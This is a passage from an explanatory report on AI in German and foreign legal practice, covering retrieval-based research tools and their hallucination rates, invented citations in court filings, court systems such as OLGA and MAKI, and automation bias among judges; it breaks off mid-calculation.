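Even when a court decides the question, the share of judges who voted for the result differs from the probability of that result. When a Strasbourg Chamber finds a violation by five votes to two, the judgment binds the state just as a unanimous one would. Suppose each of the seven judges independently had a 71% chance (five in seven) of voting for a violation. A majority would then find a violation about 89% of the time. Real judges influence each other, so the true figure would be different, but a model trained to answer 71% would probably underestimate the chance that the court finds a violation.

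For forecasting outcomes, the court's result is the better label, though a dataset can also record the judges' votes. A lawyer who wants to know how the Chamber will rule needs only a forecast of the result, but a lawyer deciding whether to request a Grand Chamber hearing would also want to know how many judges dissented.

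## Legal research tools built on case law

A lawyer who takes on the Leipzig tenant's case needs earlier rulings to cite and may use an AI research assistant to find them. These assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from search results. Errors in outcome labels don't affect them, but they can find only rulings that courts have published, and the search program and the language model also introduce errors.

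### From a question to a cited answer

The developer first splits every decision into passages, often single paragraphs, and stores each passage with the decision's court, date and file number. The developer then indexes the passages for keyword search, embedding search or both.

Keyword search ranks passages by how many of the question's words they contain. In BM25, a standard formula for this, rare words count for more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. This works well when searching for a file number or a section of a statute. But a tenant who asks about black patches behind a wardrobe may miss every judgment that uses only the word "mould".

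Embedding search can close this gap. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question, and the program compares the lists:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|},$$

where $q$ is the list for the question and $d$ the list for the passage. The maximum is 1, and a higher result means that the texts are closer in meaning. A passage can be close in meaning and still be useless in law, however. A ruling on mould in a flat that somebody bought has much the same vocabulary as one on a rented flat, although different rules apply.

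The program gives the language model the question and the highest-ranked passages, perhaps ten, and instructs it to answer from these texts and cite them. Some assistants search several times, and the model rewrites the query after each round. The lawyer then receives a few paragraphs with links to the decisions.

### Where the answer can go wrong

Suppose the Leipzig local court has already decided a case just like the tenant's, and refused any rent reduction because the tenant in that case had caused the mould by drying laundry in a closed room. The table shows what can go wrong when the lawyer asks about such cases.

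| Failure | Example | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Decision missing | The court never published the ruling | Corpus |
| Decision not retrieved | The ruling ranks 40th, and the model gets only ten passages | Search program |
| Decision outdated | The regional court reversed the ruling, but the database holds only the first judgment | Corpus |
| Decision misread | The answer presents the landlord's argument as the court's view | Language model |
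| Decision invented | The answer cites a Leipzig ruling that does not exist | Language model |

The corpus can also contribute to the failures in the last two rows. If a program has labelled one party's version as the court's reasons, the model is more likely to misread it. If the search returns nothing useful, the model should report that it found nothing, but it may instead produce a citation that only looks right.

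Higher courts overturn some published rulings. A developer can link a ruling to the appeal ruling that overturned it if the database contains both, but if the higher court didn't publish its ruling, the assistant can't detect the reversal. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is not enough, because its value also depends on the source's date, jurisdiction, court and status. A dissent can't support the same claim as a statute in force. Even a very good model can't take these details into account if the corpus lacks them or gets them wrong.

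A lawyer using such a tool gets a correct account of a decisive ruling with probability $a \times r \times u$, where $a$ is the chance that the ruling is in the database, $r$ the chance that the program retrieves it if it is there, and $u$ the chance that the model then uses it correctly. If $a$ is 50%, $r$ is 80% and $u$ is 95%, the result is 38%. A perfect search program and a perfect language model would raise it only to 50%. For rulings of German local courts, $a$ is probably well below 5%. A missing ruling matters less when the law is settled, because another published ruling will then support the same point.

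### Early tests and commercial products

Dahl and colleagues ran the first large test in 2024, on language models without access to a database. They asked the models questions with checkable answers about US federal cases, such as which judge had written the opinion. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the rates of hallucination (false or unsupported statements) as ranging from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Both models are obsolete, and few lawyers would now rely on a model's memory for such questions.

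In *Hallucination‐Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), including some of the same researchers, tested three products that search real case law: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, including the one in Westlaw. They registered their plan in advance, which kept them from adjusting the test to the results. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was wrong or if the cited source didn't support it. Each product hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 alone but far more often than the advertising suggested. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* advises caution with these figures in 2026 because they appear to come from older versions of the products.

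A later comparison by the testing company Vals AI, in October 2025, found that both legal and general AI tools answered research questions more accurately than lawyers, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third large provider, vLex, withdrew before publication, so the test can't show how much the products in the earlier study have improved.

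A single accuracy score also doesn't show what caused the errors. One commentator in *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* speculated that some tools might cover only certain jurisdictions or use outdated data, problems that a better language model would not fix.

### Independent tests from 2026

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built eight research systems by combining two search methods with four language models. They asked 149 questions in English about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil law. They split each answer into claims and counted it as faulty if at least one claim was unsupported or contradicted. The table gives the share of faulty answers for the newest and the weakest of the four models.

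| Model and search method | GDPR | Civil law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keyword search | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5, embedding search | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, keyword search | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, embedding search | 48.3% | 32.1% |

Replacing keyword search with another method raised GPT-5's share of faulty answers by 14 to 16 percentage points, so a lawyer can't judge a tool by its language model alone. Llama, however, did worse with keyword search on the civil law questions.

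Long answers also make a low error rate look worse. With keyword search, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, of which only 1.5% were faulty. If errors were spread at random, the share of answers with at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^{18} \approx 24\%,$$

which is close to the measured 20%. A lawyer would have to check about 18 claims to find the faulty one, and in four out of five answers there would be none.

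Das and colleagues also count answers that contain an outright contradiction, but this count is hard to use because for several systems it is higher than the count of all faulty answers, which should include it. Their data contain only three questions about a particular time or jurisdiction, so the test can show little about outdated law. The test also can't measure the effect of missing court decisions, because it uses legislation.

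Legal experts wrote 142 further questions for the researchers, and those with a false premise caused many errors. A tenant who asks how many months of full rent to withhold, for example, wrongly assumes that withholding all of it is allowed. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* describes such questions as the most worrying case for people without a lawyer, because the model may accept the mistake and base its advice on it.

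In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether seven models could tell if a court decision supports a short explanation of it. Lawyers in the United States often add such explanations in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the threat qualified for bail". Demir and Canbaz had a language model write 3,396 of them for 85 decisions of New York's highest court. A quarter were supported by the decision, half contradicted it, and a quarter contained something the decision didn't mention. Each model received the full decision with one explanation at a time and had to classify the explanation as one of these three types.

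The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. On average, the models wrongly accepted 15.4% of the explanations that added content the decision didn't mention, but only 4.3% of those that contradicted the decision. Much of this gap comes from one older model, Llama 3.3, which accepted almost half of the explanations with added content. Without it, the average error rate for added content drops to about 10%. For Gemini 3 Flash the two rates were nearly equal, at 3.7% and 3.4%, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to prepare the test material.

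The hardest explanations to assess mentioned a plausible precedent that the court had never cited. Models also sometimes credited the majority with a dissenting judge's view, or the reverse. Some of the remaining errors are debatable. Most models accepted an explanation that described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", although the decision gave only the section number of that offence. The test counted this as an error, but many lawyers would have accepted the explanation too.

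### German exam cases

The most extensive recent test for German law is *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), which gave 12 AI systems 596 exam-style cases and 531 short questions on legal principles. Of the cases, 581 come from a journal for law students and 15 are new. Each case presents a set of facts and requires a full solution that names the relevant provision, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and states the result.

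A language model graded the solutions on the German scale from 0 to 18 points, where 4 is a pass. On the journal cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 83%, GPT-5.4 78% and Claude Opus 4.7 76%. Smaller systems did much worse, and one passed only 26%. Newer models would probably score higher. On the short questions, the most accurate system gave the right yes-or-no answer 83% of the time.

The grades are less precise than they look, though human grades are too. The grading model's scores correlated at 0.76 with those of human reviewers. In an earlier experiment by Hufeld, 23 people graded the same 15 beginners' exams, and the highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average. The journal's published solutions may also have been in the systems' training data. But the three leading systems each passed at least 14 of the 15 new cases, so memorization is unlikely to be the main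 reason they did well.

These results show that the leading systems can apply German law competently to facts that somebody has already established, but not that they can do research, because Nagl and colleagues did not enable search or other tools. An exam author also chooses the facts with the solution in mind, much as a judge does when writing a judgment. In the Leipzig case, the lawyer would first have to find out where the mould came from, and the legal answer might depend on how the local court treats wet laundry, which no exam question covers.

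The study comes closer to legal practice when it compares people working with and without AI. The participants, most of them law students, had two hours for each case. Everyone could use legal databases and the internet, and those who could also use language models wrote measurably better solutions.

### Commentaries written from court decisions

German lawyers often start their research with a commentary, a reference work that goes through a statute section by section and collects the views of courts and scholars. Prior, Wais and Grabmair (2025) tried to produce commentaries automatically in *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation*. They downloaded 4,555 Federal Court of Justice decisions that cite the Civil Code and chose four often-cited sections that cover good faith, damages for breach of duty, unjust enrichment and liability for wrongful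 acts.

The program split the courts' reasons into paragraphs, and GPT-4o summarised how each paragraph applied the section and extracted keywords. The program converted the keywords into embeddings and grouped similar ones into clusters. A language model then wrote a heading and a text for each cluster, and four models each merged these headings and texts into a commentary. The process takes minutes and can run again whenever the court issues a new decision.

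A member of the team with legal training rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The best model, GPT-4.5, averaged 4.4 across five criteria. But no model averaged more than 3.75 on whether the cited decisions supported the statements before them. The ratings are one person's judgement, and the models date from early 2025, so current models may well do better.

All the commentaries also lacked a discussion of contested questions with the arguments on each side, which lawyers particularly want from a commentary. Prior and colleagues say this is because they had only court decisions to work from, as the books and journals in which scholars argue with the courts are in commercial databases. These arguments matter because a ruling of the Federal Court of Justice does not generally bind other courts in later cases, so a lawyer whose position is weak under that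 court's rulings can still ask a local court to depart from them.

The choice of court probably contributed too. The Federal Court of Justice often takes a case because lower courts disagree, and its ruling normally ends the dispute. The data did not include the conflicting lower-court rulings. But the court's judgments often summarise the competing views before choosing one, so some conflicts must have been in the texts and been lost during processing. The program discarded keywords that didn't fit into a cluster of at least 20, which is likely to remove minority opinions first. Adding books and lower-court rulings might therefore not be enough unless the clustering also changes.

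Commercial tools can overcome the shortage of legal literature if a publisher owns them. beck-aktuell's *In eigener Sache* (2026) announced in September that its parent company, the legal publisher C.H.Beck, was becoming the majority owner of the legal AI Noxtua and investing more than €100 million. A tool with access to a publisher's commentaries could report conflicts of opinion that a tool built on freely available court decisions would miss. It would still lack the routine rulings that neither the courts nor the publisher released.

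### Lower courts and little-cited cases

Low publication rates make research tools less complete, and would also make them less reliable if errors were more common for obscure decisions. Dahl and colleagues found evidence that errors follow this pattern in models without a database. The models hallucinated more about cases from the federal trial courts than about Supreme Court cases, and less about prominent cases, probably because a famous case appears in thousands of training texts and an ordinary one in few or none.

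Once a research assistant has retrieved a ruling, the model can work from its text. There is no obvious reason why it should misread local courts more often than high courts, except that local judgments may be shorter and less carefully structured. Errors should be more common in the steps before retrieval, because local rulings are less likely to be in the database and fewer later decisions cite them.

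Half of the Civil Code's sections appear in no more than three of the decisions that Prior and colleagues collected. For the four sections they chose for the commentary experiment, each decision supplied about five to nine paragraphs. At that rate, three decisions would yield 15 to 28 paragraphs, which might not be enough for a single cluster. The resulting commentary would have a long chapter on good faith but perhaps nothing on a rarely litigated section.

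The 2026 tests do not settle the question for current tools. Das and colleagues used legislation, and Demir and Canbaz used only decisions from New York's highest court. Weblaw's *AI Legal Research Challenge* announced a live contest between research tools in Zurich in June 2026 that was to include decisions of cantonal courts, which rank below the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. A proper test would draw the same number of rulings from each level of court, including unpublished ones, use the same kinds of questions for each, and record whether a wrong answer came from a decision that was missing, not retrieved or misread.

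### Invented citations in German courts

German courts have now dealt with several filings that contain invented rulings. Rechtsanwaltskammer Köln's *Kammerforum digital* (2026), the magazine of the Cologne bar, noted in March that the first cases of lawyers copying hallucinated results into their filings without checking them had recently become public. One case came before the Cologne local court.

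The clearest example is an order of the Federal Labour Court of 30 September 2026, which Albrecht (2026), in *BAG*, quotes at length. A claimant's lawyer had asked the court to allow an appeal, in a filing that cited four decisions that did not exist. All four had plausible dates and file numbers, and two had page references to a law journal. One of the file numbers belonged to a criminal case. The filing also cited three real decisions, two of the Federal Labour Court and one of the Federal Constitutional Court, for things they did not contain.

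A lawyer has to represent the claimant in this procedure. The court held that a filing meets this requirement only if it is the lawyer's own intellectual work, or if the lawyer has at least checked it and taken full responsibility for it. Since any conscientious check would have revealed the false citations, the court concluded that the lawyer hadn't made one and rejected the request as inadmissible. The claimant lost the chance of an appeal because of the lawyer's mistake. The court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, lists the order under the keyword "hallucinated" rulings.

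Other courts have ruled similarly. In August 2026, the higher administrative court of Baden-Württemberg held that adopting an AI-written filing without checking it can violate the duty to be represented by a lawyer (Albrecht 2026, *VGH Baden-Württemberg*). The Bavarian Constitutional Court charged the maximum fee of €3,000 for a filing with invented judgments (Schebitz 2026, *KI-Schriftsatz*).

A filing can also fail even if it contains no false citations. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice considered a criminal appeal whose grounds consisted largely of general phrases. The defence complained, for example, that the trial court should have discussed whether the defendant could still have continued the crime. The trial court had discussed this, explaining that the victim had fled into a supermarket's storeroom and that people there had called the police. The Federal Court of Justice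 accepted the filing as valid despite its doubts, but warned that an AI-written text may not count as grounds of appeal if the lawyer has not substantially checked it. Burhoff (2026), in *KI I*, considers this a clear warning to lawyers, but does not object to their using AI for research if they check the results.

All of these errors were in filings, not rulings. The cases can't show how common the problem is, because they include only false citations that a court noticed and wrote about in a published decision.

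### What a lawyer can find by checking

The usual reply to these concerns is that lawyers and judges can check the sources. The German Federal Bar's guidance, *Hinweise zum Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)* (Remmertz, 2026), requires lawyers to check every AI-generated text and every reference in it. Checking only a sample is not enough, because nobody can tell which references are wrong just by looking at them.

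Lawyers can easily detect invented decisions of the highest courts. They can enter the file number in a free database and see within a minute that, for example, the Federal Labour Court never issued the ruling. Invented local court rulings are harder to detect because real but unpublished rulings are also missing from the database, so a lawyer would have to ask the court for a copy. An invented Leipzig local court ruling is therefore more likely to survive a check than an invented Federal Court of Justice ruling.

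Checking a citation also exposes misreadings if the lawyer reads the decision and not just its headnote. In the New York test, only eight of the 3,396 explanations fooled all seven models, so a lawyer could have several models check each citation and read the decision closely when they disagree. Finding out whether a ruling was overturned takes another search, which succeeds only if the appeal decision is public.

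But checking the cited decisions can't reveal a missing one. Suppose the assistant cites five rulings that let tenants with mould reduce their rent by 20% or more. The lawyer opens all five and finds that they are real, still valid and correctly summarised. If the Leipzig local court has allowed only 10% in 30 unpublished cases, the lawyer won't learn that from the five rulings. The same applies if the assistant overlooks the decisive issue, such as the laundry, which is a risk Remmertz warns of as well.

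A second database helps to find missing cases if its contents differ from the first, as those of Lexis and Westlaw did for American immigration appeals. The opposing lawyer may also supply them, since each side has a reason to look for rulings in its favour. But a large landlord that has often been to court has its own file of unpublished judgments and can choose which to show the court, while the tenant has only the public ones. The judge may be the best safeguard, because judges know how their court has decided similar cases, but a tenant who has already withheld the rent learns this too late.

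Research tools could at least show users the gaps in their databases. For example, an assistant answering a question about mould could show how many tenancy rulings from the Leipzig local court its database contains, and from which years. If there were only two, the lawyer would know to ask a colleague who regularly appears before that court.

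## AI systems in the work of courts

Judges use AI research assistants too. In April 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia was testing two of them, from the publishers C.H.Beck and juris, with its entire court staff, according to Ministerium der Justiz Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Wie ist der aktuelle Stand bei KI-Themen in der Justiz NRW?* (2026). Some courts also run AI on case files, and mistakes there can pass directly into a ruling.

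The harm from an AI system's mistake depends on the task. Suppose a passenger sues an airline in the Frankfurt local court because a flight arrived nearly four hours late, and the airline blames a thunderstorm. The table lists five uses of AI in such a case, starting with the one that normally has the least influence on the result.

| Use | What the judge receives | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
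| Sorting files | A pile of thunderstorm cases that includes this one | The judge hears the case alongside unrelated ones |
| Extracting facts | The route, the delay and its cause | A delay of 2 hours 50 minutes instead of 3 hours 50 defeats the claim |
| Suggesting text blocks | Ready-made paragraphs on thunderstorms | The reasons fit a different case |
| Finding similar cases | Earlier rulings on bad weather | The judge follows rulings that aren't typical |
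| Recommending an outcome | "Dismiss the claim", or a sum | The judge adopts the wrong result |

According to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Justiz Baden-Württemberg* (2025), the state's justice ministry was not pursuing systems that propose decisions with reasons. The Ministerium der Justiz Nordrhein-Westfalen reports that the state doesn't use AI to calculate average prison sentences or damages from judgments. In practice, the boundary between sorting cases and recommending decisions is less clear, because a program that sorts an appeal into a group with its own standard rejection comes close to recommending that rejection.

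### Why air-passenger cases suit software

Passengers may be entitled to compensation if their flight is at least three hours late, and the amount depends mainly on the flight distance, according to DigitalService's *Air passenger rights*. Most of these cases therefore depend on a few facts that a program can look for. The files are also very similar. Specialised law firms submit long briefs assembled from text blocks, according to Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg's *KI entlastet die Brandenburger Justiz* (2024). In Justizministerkonferenz's *Effizientere Bearbeitung von Fluggastrechteklagen bei Gericht durch den Einsatz von digitalen Systemen* (2021), the justice ministers noted that both passengers and airlines were already using legal software.

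German courts had 125,000 air-passenger cases in 2023, 80% more than the year before, according to a paper from the Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen. The Cologne local court alone had about 37,300. In the first half of 2026, the local courts at the 20 largest airport locations received 53,150 claims, a drop of 20%, but *Weniger Fluggastklagen gegen Airlines* (2026) still puts the yearly total at about 100,000.

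The Cologne mould case is a much worse fit because its file contains photographs and a surveyor's report, and damp flats differ from one another. Even the thunderstorm case has a difficult part, because the judge has to assess whether the airline could reasonably have avoided the delay. Software can find the paragraph in which the airline argues that it couldn't, but the judge still has to decide whether the argument is right.

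### OLGA in Stuttgart

The best-documented German system, OLGA (short for "Oberlandesgericht-Assistent"), handles claims by car owners. Thousands of owners sued after it emerged that manufacturers had apparently fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions mainly during official tests. Spoenle (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal* that more than 13,000 diesel appeals were pending at the Stuttgart higher regional court in 2023. The court and IBM developed OLGA in about six months and trained it on the electronic files of these appeals.

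For each appeal, OLGA searches the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply for facts the judges have specified, such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer recalled the car. It also sorts the cases into groups the judges have defined. A presiding judge can then, for example, list all appeals that involve the same engine and the same law firm, and hear them on one day.

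German law allows a court to reject a plainly hopeless appeal without a hearing. For these cases, OLGA fills in a standard decision with details such as the purchase price and the mileage. Judges can open the passage each detail came from. If OLGA finds contradictory information, it can't assign the case to a single group, so a judge has to. Spoenle reports that this happens in "quite a few" cases, but gives no number.

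In 2023, following a ruling of the European Court of Justice, the Federal Court of Justice decided that owners could receive compensation, normally 5% to 15% of the purchase price, even if the manufacturer had not acted intentionally. The judges had to redefine what OLGA looks for, because the amount now depended on facts such as the car's current mileage and resale value. Many files lacked these facts, so the court had to ask the parties for them, and thousands more files from before the decision would not have helped.

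The new calculation adds the car's resale value to the benefit the owner has had from driving it. Suppose the car cost €30,000, the driving was worth €19,000 and the car would still sell for €12,000. The total of €31,000 exceeds the price, so no damage remains and the court can reject the claim. If some damage remains, OLGA can calculate it, and the court can send the parties the estimate and invite them to settle. The judges wrote the formulas OLGA uses, but the estimate is a sum for a specific case, which is very close to a recommended outcome.

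The court tested this procedure in 2024 with at most 100 cases per panel, then gradually extended it to all its pending diesel appeals. The higher regional court in Karlsruhe also uses OLGA, according to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg.

### FRAUKE, MAKI and KAI

The program FRAUKE began at the Frankfurt local court, which receives around 15,000 air-passenger cases a year, according to Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg's *Hessen und Brandenburg kooperieren beim KI-Projekt „FraUKe“* (2023). It analyses the briefs, extracts the basic data and suggests text blocks for the judgment. The suggestions depend on the operative part of the judgment, according to *KI-basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz* (2024) by IBM, the developer. The judge therefore seems to choose the result before the program offers reasons for it, which is a sensible safeguard.

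Lower Saxony started developing MAKI, an assistant for mass claims, in 2023. Judges can ask it questions about an electronic file through a chat window. It also collects recurring details, groups similar files and proposes suitable decision templates. Several ordinary courts in Lower Saxony have been testing it since late 2024, and a project group at the Hildesheim social court joined in 2025. Brandenburg, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia support the project, but in April 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia's justice ministry could not yet say when testing would start in that state.

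KAI is named after the local court in Königs Wusterhausen, near Berlin's airport. It searches earlier rulings for recurring questions and legal arguments, and shows the arguments side by side. To train it, Brandenburg's justice ministry had thousands of judgments and orders anonymised from the local court and the court that hears its appeals. The project had cost about €140,000 by December 2024. *Brandenburg treibt Digitalisierung der Justiz konsequent voran* (Ministerium der Justiz und für Digitalisierung Brandenburg, 2026) reports that in August 2026 judges were using KAI for research in air-passenger cases and the state was extending it.

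| System | Reads | Produces | Training data | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLGA | First judgment, grounds of appeal, reply | Groups, key facts, completed templates, damage estimates | Files of more than 13,000 appeals | In use in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe |
| FRAUKE | Briefs | Key facts, text blocks | Not stated | Tested in Frankfurt |
| MAKI | Electronic files | Summaries, groups, decision templates | Not stated | Under test in Lower Saxony |
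| KAI | Earlier rulings | Arguments for and against | Thousands of rulings from two courts | In use for research |

In all four projects the judge decides the case. The official accounts contain no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often OLGA assigns an appeal to the wrong group or MAKI misreads a delay. Experts who assessed an earlier file-reading program, Codefy, for the Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen expected mostly positive effects. They also had no details of how accurately it marked passages, although its value depended on that accuracy.

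### The justice ministries' own language model

A more ambitious project, the Generatives Sprachmodell der Justiz (GSJ), could eventually help with the mould case. North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria are developing this language model for the courts with the University of Cologne and the Technical University of Munich. About 30 judges helped choose its intended tasks, which are drafting the facts section of a judgment, building a timeline of events and setting out both parties' accounts side by side.

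The project has about 10,000 real court files on traffic and tenancy law from North Rhine-Westphalia. Six people who have passed the first state law examination are marking them up to show how a judge works through a file. The state's Ministry of Justice justifies this work by noting that existing language models have generally not been trained on German court files, which are confidential.

In April 2026 the project did not yet have its own model, because the researchers first had to test the software that anonymises the files. The Munich team had meanwhile connected a prototype to a large, freely available language model and demonstrated it on real files. The ministry calls the results promising but gives no figures. General models have improved quickly, so it would be worth checking whether the specially trained model still performs better than the newest of them when it is ready.

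A model that drafts the facts of a judgment has to choose what to mention. If the draft leaves out a tenant's complaint about the lift, a busy judge may forget to rule on it. The model could learn to make such omissions from finished judgments. A good test would therefore count how many of the parties' claims are missing from the drafts, as well as how many sentences are wrong.

### What internal files repair

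Using a court's internal files solves the publication problem described earlier. The Frankfurt local court receives more air-passenger cases in one year than the 13,495 decisions labelled as coming from local courts in the Open Legal Data corpus. The files also include settled cases and briefs that lawyers wrote before anyone knew the result, so a model that reads those briefs gets the same kind of input in training as in use.

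This advantage depends on which documents the developer takes from the files. OLGA processes briefs but also the first-instance judgment. KAI was trained on rulings, which probably included many that never reached a public database, but the judges who wrote them knew the outcome when they described the facts.

Other defects remain whichever court files a developer uses. The files exclude disputes that never reached a court, and those from settled cases don't show what the judge would have decided. OLGA's files all came from appeals, and the law governing those cases changed. Lawyers can disagree about how to mark up a confidential file, as they do with published rulings, and the ministry's account of GSJ does not mention whether two people ever mark up the same file.

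Outsiders also can't inspect internal data. Researchers found many of the errors in public corpora by downloading the data and counting. For internal court files, they have to rely on what the ministry reports.

Bitkom argues that OLGA, FRAUKE and MAKI would improve if courts published more decisions. That may be true for finding similar cases or drafting reasons. The argument is much less convincing for extracting facts from briefs, since published rulings don't contain the briefs. The industry has a good case for more publication, but the example of OLGA doesn't support it strongly.

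### Evidence on speed and consistency

Owners filed more than 28,000 diesel appeals in Stuttgart, and by autumn 2025 fewer than 5,000 remained. Spoenle credits OLGA with helping the judges reduce the backlog quickly. It very likely saved time, because briefs in these cases can exceed 180 pages and would otherwise have to be searched by hand for the car's mileage.

But the figure doesn't measure how much of the reduction was due to the software. The Federal Court of Justice had resolved the main legal question in 2023, which made the remaining appeals easier to decide or settle. Diesel cases also fell rapidly in the lower courts in 2025. The court using the software had four specialised panels, and judges who handle hundreds of similar cases get faster without any software. Air-passenger claims fell by 20% in the first half of 2026, so any court that introduced a new tool that year would have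 seen its backlog improve anyway.

In the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's paper, the state's justice ministry argues that specialised systems such as OLGA need less training data than general ones, give more predictable results and make errors easier to trace. This is plausible for a program that looks for 20 known facts, but the ministry offers no comparison, and it was writing in early 2025, when general models were weaker than they are today.

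Consistency is harder to assess. If OLGA groups 500 identical appeals together, the judges will probably decide them alike, which is fair to the owners, but they may decide all 500 wrongly. To claim a benefit, a court would have to show that its judges decide similar cases alike more often than before and that their decisions are at least as good.

A court could answer most of these questions with a simple experiment, randomly assigning incoming files to judges working with or without the tool and comparing the time taken, the results and the share overturned on appeal. A University of Göttingen team is studying Lower Saxony's trial with €72,000 from the state over two years, but according to idw's *Künstliche Intelligenz unterstützt Richterinnen und Richter in Zivilprozessen*, the study covers the requirements and limits of such a system rather than its effect on rulings.

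### Prediction trials in France

France tested prediction software in its courts earlier than Germany, and with little success. In 2017 judges at the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai tried Predictice, a commercial program that used past decisions to estimate the chance of winning and the likely award. The judges in Rennes found that it added nothing useful to the search tools they already had. The court's president, Xavier Ronsin, complained that the program gave absurd results because it confused the words in a judgment with the reasons for the decision.

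Watson and colleagues later measured this problem in British employment rulings. The program was an early version, and a modern language model would read the reasons far better, but it would still rely on texts that judges wrote after the decision.

The French justice ministry then tried to build its own system, DataJust. A decree of March 2020 allowed the ministry to develop it for two years, using appeal decisions from 2017 to 2019 in personal injury cases. The program was to extract the sums that victims had demanded, insurers had offered and courts had awarded for each type of injury. The ministry wanted to turn these into a guide for judges, and to help victims and insurers settle out of court.

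Lawyers feared that the guide's averages would become fixed amounts. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected their legal challenges to the project in December 2021, but the ministry abandoned it in January 2022. According to press reports, the ministry had concluded that reliable results would take more resources than it could justify.

Even with more money, the choice of data would have been a problem, because awards on appeal are a questionable guide to ordinary settlements.

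### Similar cases in China

China kept its tools and made using them part of judges' duties. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court introduced a system that shows judges earlier rulings in similar cases. Since July 2020 judges have had to search for similar cases in certain situations, for example when the law offers no clear rule. Courts in Jiangsu province have also tried software that compares a draft judgment with past rulings and warns of an unusual result.

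The court wants similar cases to be decided alike across a huge country. But if a warning system were trained on the public record of Chinese rulings, which has large gaps, it could flag a judge's ruling as unusual even when that ruling was typical of the cases courts actually decide.

In 2024 the Supreme People's Court opened a second, much smaller database of selected cases, which judges must also consult. The selected cases, like the leading cases in German corpora, are a poor guide to what courts normally do.

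### How a judge can come to rely on a wrong suggestion

German ministries rely on the judge to catch the software's mistakes. In *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2026), the German federal government (Bundesregierung) describes human oversight as a central means of detecting errors. It also lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much, among the risks of AI in courts. These two positions are hard to combine because automation bias weakens that oversight.

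In the thunderstorm case, the program could find the word "thunderstorm" in the airline's brief, put the case in the corresponding group and offer a template that dismisses the claim. It might not highlight page 60 of the passenger's reply, where the lawyer pointed out that all the other airlines took off on time. A judge with 40 files to finish that day could then click on the highlighted passage, see that the airline did mention a storm, and sign because the extraction was correct.

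Links to the source, like those in OLGA, help a judge check what the program found. They don't reveal what it overlooked.

The effect of a program's mistakes on rulings depends on how well judges check its output. Suppose the program offers the wrong template in 50 of 1,000 cases. A judge who reads each file in full might notice 40 of these mistakes and make 10 wrong rulings, while a judge who checks only the highlighted passages might notice 20 and make 30. If judges without the program would get 20 of the 1,000 cases wrong, the program halves the first judge's errors and increases the second's by half. Testing the program without judges would not show which of these results to expect.

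Experiments with legal professionals have had mixed results. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and roll a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. The participants first considered whether the sentence in months should be higher or lower than that number, and then chose a sentence. Although they knew the number was meaningless, those who had rolled 9 chose about eight months on average, and those who had rolled 3 chose about five.

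The experiment used an invented case and no AI, but it is relevant to a program that calculates damages. The judges in Stuttgart can award between 5% and 15% of the price. If the program shows 10%, they may well award closer to 10% than they would have without it.

A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, found much less influence. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,900 criminal cases in which a judge decided whether to release a defendant before trial. The judge received a computer-generated risk score with a recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The score had little effect on the decisions overall. A later analysis of the same experiment found that it did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions on cash bail.

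The American judge had an independent opinion and had to decide only one narrow question. A German judge with a finished draft can save an hour by accepting it, so the temptation to accept is greater. Neither experiment tested that situation, but courts could test it by giving judges old files, some with a deliberately wrong template, and counting how many mistakes they correct.

### When assisted rulings become training data

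A wrong suggestion can affect many cases beyond the one it was made for if later versions of the program learn from the resulting ruling. *KI-Projekt MAKI* (2025), from the Ministerium der Justiz und für Digitalisierung Brandenburg, describes a plan that would make this possible. Using text blocks that judges write and adapt themselves, MAKI is to learn how each user works, recognise comparable cases and draw on decisions already made.

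The loop would begin when a judge dismisses a claim against an airline over a thunderstorm and saves the reasons as a text block. MAKI would match the next thunderstorm case to that block and suggest it. If the judge accepted the suggestion, the program would then have two earlier rulings in favour of the airline, although a judge had worked through the question only in the first case.

A calculation shows what this does to the data. Suppose judges who think for themselves dismiss 60% of thunderstorm claims, and the program always suggests dismissal because that is the more common result. If judges accept the suggestion without further thought in a share $s$ of cases, the share of dismissals becomes

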